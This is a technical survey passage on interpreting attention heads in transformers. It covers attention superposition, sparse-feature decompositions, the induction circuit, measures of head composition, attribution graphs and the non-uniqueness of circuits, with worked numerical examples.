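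Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports this behaviour in one-layer transformers trained on random sequences in which certain three-token patterns of this kind occurred more often than chance. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the model spread each pattern over at least two heads. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describes a model trained to compress five known attention rules into two heads. The rules settled into a regular geometric arrangement, and superposition tended to appear only when the OV matrices of the true rules were sparse. The model received the five correct attention patterns as input and only learned how to mix them, so the experiment doesn't show that a real QK matrix could produce the mixtures.

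Toy models also depend on the researcher's idea of the rules. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* used a different kind of three-token pattern. A critic objected that such patterns may not be the natural way to divide up an attention layer, in which case a puzzling arrangement of heads may just be an algorithm the researcher has not recognised. One of the people behind the post replied that they were now much less impressed by the result.

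### Evidence in real models

Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model using multi-token transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to predict a layer's output through sparse features. In the multi-token version, each feature reads a property at one position and writes a direction at another, using its own weighted combination of the layer's real attention patterns to move the information. One of the 100,000 features attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

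Jermyn and colleagues compared this with a version in which each feature could use only one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often attended between unrelated tokens. They call this a moderate update towards attention superposition. However, the unrestricted version has other advantages, such as being able to subtract one head's pattern from another's, and some of its features did attend negatively to the previous token. Its better reconstruction shows that combinations of heads are convenient units for describing the model, but not that the model uses them as units.

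They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together. At equal error, it needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. They regard this as significant evidence that attention represents things across layers. A large part of the saving could come just from the many properties that the residual stream carries unchanged from layer 4 to layer 10, since two separate autoencoders would represent each of these twice.

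In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attention features span several heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. For them, an example must be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. Haiku's line-breaking heads with different offsets don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself. The team would also like to find a feature that is spread across the weak activations of many heads, each of which has a clear but different role when strongly active. Sampling only strong activations would miss such a feature.

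### Learned units that cut across heads

Researchers can learn features without assuming that each one belongs to a single head. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a feature for questions that begin with "Which". Three heads each explained more than 10% of the feature's variance, and together they moved information from the earlier "Which".

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced whole attention layers in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B with thousands of small units trained to match the original layer's output. Each unit writes along a single direction. A Pythia layer has 12 heads, and its replacement has about 6,000 units, of which 64 are active at each token.

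The units recovered known behaviours, including induction, and gave some new detail. For "36+62=", three Llama units picked up the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. In 24 comparisons of how well a language model could explain them, the units beat sparse autoencoder features 6 times, lost 3 times and tied 15 times.

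He and colleagues then counted how many original Pythia heads are needed to account for 90% of each unit. About half the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter three or more. Their main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, which matches only the group that needed three or more. A unit spread over two heads may also reflect duplication. For example, a unit that performs induction for "you" comes almost equally from L5H0 and L5H7, which are both induction heads.

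The units have fewer independent matching rules than their number suggests. In Pythia, groups of 64 units share query and key weights, and performance fell sharply when He and colleagues gave the units fewer query and key dimensions than an original head. Most units were also inactive. In one test, the original heads' query and key weights worked nearly as well as newly learned ones, leaving 12.4% of the output variance unexplained compared with 11.3%.

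*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weights directly into components, and reports that those in attention layers usually span several heads. It traces three behaviours this way in one early layer, including attending to the previous token and moving information from the last syntactic boundary.

Units that span several heads can also wrongly combine separate jobs. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies a model that relates images to text, argues that if one head detects a shape and another detects a written word, an encoder trained on all the heads together can merge the two into one unit, while an encoder restricted to a single head can't. This argument assumes that heads divide the work cleanly, which is the point in dispute. Luger and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that units with one output direction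 split up a job such as copying, which needs many directions.

### Choosing what to describe

We can describe the same computation in terms of a single head, a pair of directions, or a group of heads, and use the tests to choose between these descriptions. The best one is the shortest description that passes the tests on held-out text.

1. Sample the head's attention on broad text at every level of weight, and look for one rule that reproduces the pattern at all of them. If a short rule succeeds, describe the whole head. This is also the right choice for a head such as L3H0 in GPT-2 small, which would need a long list of direction pairs.
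2. If the head needs several unrelated rules, find the direction pairs that carry the score for each one. Delete one set from the weights and check that only its job disappears, then do the same for the others. For the line-width head, deleting the year directions should stop the attention from "776" to "1" but leave the attention between newlines intact. If the jobs come apart in this way, describe the directions and state the inputs on which each set matters.
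3. If what a head writes doesn't fit the model's prediction, as with "under" and "mind", add up the outputs of the heads that attend between the same tokens. Describe the group if one rule for the sum predicts behaviour better than separate rules of the same total length, and if substituting the group's combined output changes the prediction as the rule implies.

An account's length includes its exceptions and the conditions under which it applies. "Attends to earlier related text" is shorter than three rules about newlines, years and word pieces, but it predicts much less, so it would fail the first test. In the toy example, describing the heads as a group takes three rules, one for each phrase. Describing them separately requires listing the attending words and logit changes of both heads, and the two accounts still have to be added together.

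Nobody has yet run the second test on the line-width head. Luger and colleagues propose a closely related test, finding weights for three heads that each do one of the line-width head's jobs and checking that together they reproduce the original. If none of the three choices passes for a head, a narrower claim, such as the one about foreign cities in lists, can still be sound if it specifies the inputs it covers.

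## Placing a described head in a circuit

A description of one head starts from vectors that earlier components wrote and stops at a vector that later components may or may not use. The work on L1H5, for example, explained why "cat" attends to "dog" but not what the head then writes or which components read it. A circuit account also identifies the components that wrote the directions the head matches and traces the head's output through to the prediction.

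### The induction circuit

Induction means continuing a passage by repeating what followed the current word earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two heads do this in a small model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers.

The head in the first layer is a previous-token head. Its scores depend mainly on position, and each query scores highest with the key one place back. Its OV matrix copies the previous token's identity into the current position, along directions that don't overlap much with those for the current token. Each position then holds the identities of both its own token and the one before it.

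The induction head is in the second layer. Its QK matrix gives a high score when the query token matches the token before the key, and its OV matrix copies the attended token into the prediction.

Neither head can copy a passage alone. Consider a vocabulary of three tokens and the text A B C A, which should continue with B. Let a, b and c be the directions for a position's own token and a′, b′ and c′ the directions for the token before it, all six perpendicular. The induction head gives a score of 4 when a in the query meets a′ in the key, and likewise for b and c. All other scores are zero. For the query at the final A, without the divisor √d:

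| Position | Token | Input to the key | Score | Weight | Weight without the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | a | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | b + a′ | 4 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 3 | C | c + b′ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 4 | A | a + c′ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

With both heads, the output is almost entirely a copy of B. Without the previous-token head, the key side of the QK matrix receives no previous-token information, so the output is half A, a quarter B and a quarter C, and the model predicts A.

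The algebra shows where the matching rule is located. If the previous-token head attends only one place back and has the OV matrix T_1, the input to the key at position j is x_j + T_1 x_{j−1}. The induction head's score is then

s_ij = x_iᵀ B x_j + x_iᵀ (B T_1) x_{j−1}.

The second term compares the current token with the token before the key. Its matrix, B T_1, is a product of weights from two heads, so a researcher who studies only B will not find the rule.

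Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output feeds another's keys. In Q-composition it feeds the queries, and in V-composition it feeds the values. Two heads linked by V-composition act like a single head that moves information in two steps. The only substantial composition Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer model was K-composition from one first-layer head. Ablating all the two-step paths through values had little effect on the loss.

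Elhage and colleagues first tested the mechanism by running the model on random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary word statistics could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. They then multiplied the token embeddings into both sides of B T_1 and into the copying matrix, and computed the eigenvalues. A matrix that matches each token with itself should have a mostly positive diagonal, so its eigenvalues, which add up to the sum of the diagonal, should have a positive total. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. This result was not built into the selection of the heads, because Elhage and colleagues had picked them by the size of their K-composition, which does not depend on its sign.

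Positive eigenvalues don't prove that every token matches or copies itself. The matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own score.

The same attention pattern can also come from a different circuit. Elhage and colleagues note that a second induction algorithm is possible when the residual stream contains position vectors. An earlier head could find the previous copy of the current token and retrieve its position, and a later head could use that position in its query to attend to the next one. The later head would attend to the same tokens, but through Q-composition. Ablating the previous-token head would distinguish the two circuits.

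### Measuring connections from the weights

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head comes in an earlier layer than the other, so researchers need a quick way to find the pairs that might communicate. The composition score is the usual one. For K-composition it is

‖B_2 T_1‖ / (‖B_2‖ ‖T_1‖),

where T_1 is the earlier head's OV matrix, B_2 is the later head's QK matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Transposing B_2 gives the score for Q-composition, and replacing it with the later head's OV matrix gives the score for V-composition. Elhage and colleagues subtract the value they would expect for random matrices of the same shapes. Most pairs of heads score below random. A software bug introduced an error into their original diagram of these scores, and they later added a corrected one.

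In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that the largest singular values dominate this score. Suppose an earlier head writes along direction 1 with strength 10 and along direction 2 with strength 1. One later head reads direction 1 with strength 10 and an unrelated direction 3 with strength 1. Its composition score is 100/101, or 0.99. A second later head reads direction 2 with strength 10 and direction 1 with strength 1. It reads both directions that the earlier head writes along, but its score is 14.1/101, or 0.14.

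Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength and measures how much two subspaces overlap. If the columns of U and U′ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, then

PK = ‖Uᵀ U′‖² = Σ_i cos² θ_i,

where the θ_i are the angles between the subspaces. The result runs from 0 to the number of dimensions in each subspace. In the example, the first later head gets 1 out of 2 and the second gets 2 out of 2. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2 small's residual stream, their formula gives an average of 5.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.11.

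Neither the composition score nor the projection kernel depends on the basis inside a head. But when Yamagiwa and colleagues applied a standard preprocessing step that simplifies GPT-2's weights without changing its outputs, the composition scores changed substantially while the projection kernel hardly changed. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in composition scores.

Whether to ignore strength is less clear. The composition score measures the average effect for inputs spread evenly in all directions, but real token vectors are not spread evenly. The large score terms from small singular values in Pythia also suggest that weak directions can matter. But the projection kernel gives a direction that a head barely uses the same weight as its main one.

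In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was large for exactly two output-to-key pairs, which linked the top two previous-token heads to the top induction head. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and was noisier elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues labeled 36 of the 144 heads with known roles, mostly from the indirect object identification task. They ranked all pairs and used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well the top pairs picked out these heads. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

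| Connection | Projection kernel | Composition score | Best of three other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output to query | 0.446 | 0.227 | 0.337 |
| Output to key | 0.451 | 0.352 | 0.359 |
| Output to value | 0.289 | 0.215 | 0.428 |

The projection kernel is clearly better for queries and keys, and close to chance for values. It linked L8H10, which inhibits the repeated name, to L9H6, which copies names. It also linked the previous-token heads L4H11 and L5H6 to induction heads. But its 30 highest-scoring pairs did not include the known connections from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of the name-inhibiting heads.

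Across all pairs the two measures agree closely, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of this drop is a selection effect, since choosing pairs that are high on at least one measure by itself lowers the correlation. Still, the two measures produce quite different lists of top pairs.

Yamagiwa and colleagues left out layer normalisation and feed-forward layers, and they did not test models with rotary encoding. A large overlap shows only that two heads could communicate. To find out whether they do on a particular text, the researcher has to trace what the earlier head wrote, as Franco and Crovella do with their signals.

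### Attribution graphs and pairs of features

An attribution graph traces the computation on one prompt. Its nodes are sparse features, and each connection shows how much one feature contributed to a later one. The original version replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders and freezes the attention patterns at their recorded values, which makes the contributions add up. Because the patterns are frozen, the graph shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

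This omission can remove the interesting part of the explanation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph strongly connected features on "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", which explains almost nothing about how the model found the right word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill the gap by splitting each attention score into pairs of features. A sparse autoencoder writes the residual stream as x_i = Σ_f a_f(i) d_f + b + ε_i, where a_f(i) is the strength of feature f at position i, d_f is its direction, b is a constant and ε_i is the error. The score becomes

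s_ij = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) a_g(j) d_fᵀ B d_g + terms that contain b or an error.

Each term multiplies one feature in the query by one in the key, so the researcher can list the largest terms with descriptions of both features. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, head h contributes

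a_s a_t (d_tᵀ T_h d_s) A_h(i, j),

where T_h is the head's OV matrix and A_h its attention pattern. This works only if each connection crosses a single layer, because the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. They therefore train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. In exchange, contributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only near the prompt under study.

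In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the end attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues chose 3 to 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from their keys, only in the QK computation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that other heads compensate when their patterns can change.

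In the earlier step of the circuit, the heads that moved "Aunt" to "Sally" had high scores mainly because "first name" features in the query matched "title before a name" features in the key. These heads matched content, whereas the previous-token head in the textbook two-layer model matched position. But Kamath and colleagues set positional information aside, and in a model with rotary encoding it wouldn't appear among the features at all, so we can't conclude that these heads ignore position.

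With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the text and "Aunt Mary" at the end, two matches contributed separately. "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" matched itself. The cross terms were weak. A single direction pair could not produce this because its terms are products u(f) v(g). The product of the two cross terms therefore equals the product of the two matches, so the cross terms cannot both be weak if both matches are strong.

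Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they didn't. They found no clear evidence for the hypothesis that Haiku computes the colour of a banana and compares it with "yellow". Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads changed the model's answer from yes to no. The QK eigenvalues of the first group tend to be positive and those of the second negative, which is consistent with the feature analysis.

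The method also lists terms, including negative ones, for the positions that a head did not attend to, but a researcher still has to find the important terms by hand. The error terms can hide a step entirely, as they did when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how Haiku recognises the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes a related approach without a large dictionary. It finds low-rank subspaces in which queries and keys match on a property such as semantic category, and reports how much of the score these subspaces leave unexplained.

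### Features and geometry as two descriptions

The line-breaking study described the same computation both as features and as a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each active over a range of counts, with about two active at a time. The features' directions lie near the counting curve, and moving from one feature to the next traces the curve with slight kinks. They describe the features and the curve as dual views of one object.

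The earlier circle example, in which each character takes up 2 degrees and the head turns the counts by 10, shows why the two views give the same score. Suppose nine features mark the counts 0, 20, 40 and so on up to 160, and nine more mark the widths. A count of 42 is then 0.914 of the feature for 40 plus 0.109 of the feature for 60. A width of 50 is 0.532 of each of its two neighbours. The score is the sum over four pairs of features:

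| Count feature | Width feature | Product of strengths | Interaction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0.487 | cos 10° = 0.985 | 0.479 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.487 | cos 30° = 0.866 | 0.421 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.058 | cos 50° = 0.643 | 0.037 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.058 | cos 10° = 0.985 | 0.057 |

The contributions add up to 0.995, the same as cos 6° from the geometry. But describing this head in features takes a table of 81 interactions, while describing it geometrically takes a single angle. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a complexity tax. The angle also makes it clear that the head works the same way at every width, which is hard to see in the table.

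Features are easier to find because the researcher does not need to know the variable in advance. In Haiku, the largest feature pair for a boundary head joined "the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long" with "the current count is 35 to 50", which led the team to the curves. But the team saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on synthetic text.

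The two descriptions can disagree in several ways.

- The equivalence holds only up to the reconstruction error of the features. If the head uses something in that error, the table misses it.
- Averages can hide a second variable. Gurnee and colleagues found three features for counts of roughly 20 to 45. One was active at all line widths, one preferred long lines, and one preferred counts near the end of the line. A curve of average vectors for each count cannot show this difference. The extra features could reflect real structure or just the way the dictionary divided up the space.
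- The descriptions suggest different interventions. Switching on the features for 40 and 100 together is an ordinary combination of features, but the resulting vector lies off the curve. If the model responds sensibly to such vectors, the curve is an incomplete description of what it can represent.
- The number of features could depend on the size of the dictionary. In this case dictionaries of different sizes gave very similar ranges, which is some reassurance, but other quantities may not behave as well.

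### Many attention patterns for one task

A feature table and an angle describe the same weights, but different weights can also solve the same task with attention patterns that have almost nothing in common. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* for Dyck languages, the strings of balanced brackets from the earlier tests of simplified heads. The natural solution is a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, which Friedman and colleagues found in those tests.

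Wen and colleagues study two-layer models whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. They prove that the second layer must satisfy a balance condition if the model is to predict optimally at every length. For every matching pair of brackets and any two closing-bracket queries q and q′,

(k_open − k_close) · (q − q′) = 0.

The score gap between an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket is the query. The values can then offset the gap so that the pair's two contributions cancel. The proof inserts more and more matched pairs into a string. These pairs don't change the correct prediction, but if each left a remainder, the remainders would eventually outweigh everything else. The condition is also sufficient, given a suitable first layer and a large enough feed-forward network.

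Uniform attention satisfies this condition. Suppose each opening bracket adds its type to a slot for its depth, and each closing bracket subtracts its partner's type from the same slot. For "( [ { }", the curly brackets cancel in slot 3, leaving a round bracket in slot 1 and a square one in slot 2. The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward network reads slot 2 and predicts "]". Uniform attention can also compute the depth, which equals the average of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket, divided by the start token's share. Both heads' attention patterns would be flat, although the model solves the task perfectly.

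Ordinary training also produces varied solutions, and how much they vary depends heavily on the architecture. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, single-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. Every model reached at least 97% accuracy on lengths seen in training. For each architecture, they trained models from 40 random initialisations and measured the sum of squared differences between their attention patterns on a test string. The average was 2.20 with position encoding and 2.27 without it, not far below the 2.85 between random patterns. When they fixed the first layer to one simple form, the average dropped to 0.24.

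The models were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Models that violated the balance condition more had lower accuracy, and adding a training penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy. The measure of violation combines attention scores with values, so it reflects what the head writes as well as where it attends.

A tidy attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to reproduce its input and got over 96% accuracy. Some of its heads attended neatly to closing brackets or to one bracket type, which has nothing to do with copying. The task doesn't need attention, because the residual stream can carry each token straight to the output. Another theorem shows that weights can mislead as well, since one can prune a sufficiently large random transformer into two models that compute different functions but share any chosen weight matrix. The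 theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not that training often produces them.

### What a whole-model check adds

Wen and colleagues show that a model's algorithm cannot be inferred from one attention pattern or one matrix, but they do not claim that a particular model cannot be understood. A check that includes the values and the later layers can distinguish the solutions. For example, we can replace the value of the first "(" in the string "( ) [ { }" with that of a curly bracket. The last unmatched bracket is "[", so if the head attends only to that bracket, nothing changes. If the head relies on cancellation, the round brackets no longer cancel and slot 1 contains the wrong mixture. Causal scrubbing applies this kind of replacement to every part of the account at once.

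More than one account can pass such a check. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined feed-forward networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal states under interventions, and one algorithm could match different subspaces.

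*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) later examined whether this happens in trained language models, using 75 circuits for a copying task extracted from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. An automated method tested connections one by one and removed those that barely affected the output. Four sets of prompts contained tokens from different frequency bands, and a fifth was a control. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but each circuit's distinctive connections also helped on the other bands, which suggests they were not specialised. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters, and swapping internal states between bands left the computation intact. Repeated runs on the same band also gave different circuits, so much of the difference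 comes from the extraction method.

The result partly answers the worry about non-uniqueness, because circuits that look different can be samples of one mechanism. It doesn't answer Wen and colleagues' point about separately trained models, since each group of circuits here comes from a single set of weights. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a positive control on six small transformers trained to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. They did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a head, where most geometric descriptions apply.

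They also found that the usual way of scoring a circuit overstates its accuracy. It keeps every outgoing connection from each selected component, and accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher than when only the selected connections remain. For a described head, this means testing the connection named in its description, such as the one from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys, with the head's other connections switched off. The team suggests extracting a circuit several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

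*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured non-uniqueness in another way, by testing every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high. Setting neurons to zero and resampling their values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. The rates for neurons may not apply to attention heads, but a researcher testing a head's place in a circuit can easily repeat the test with both kinds of ablation and on prompts where the model's confidence is low.
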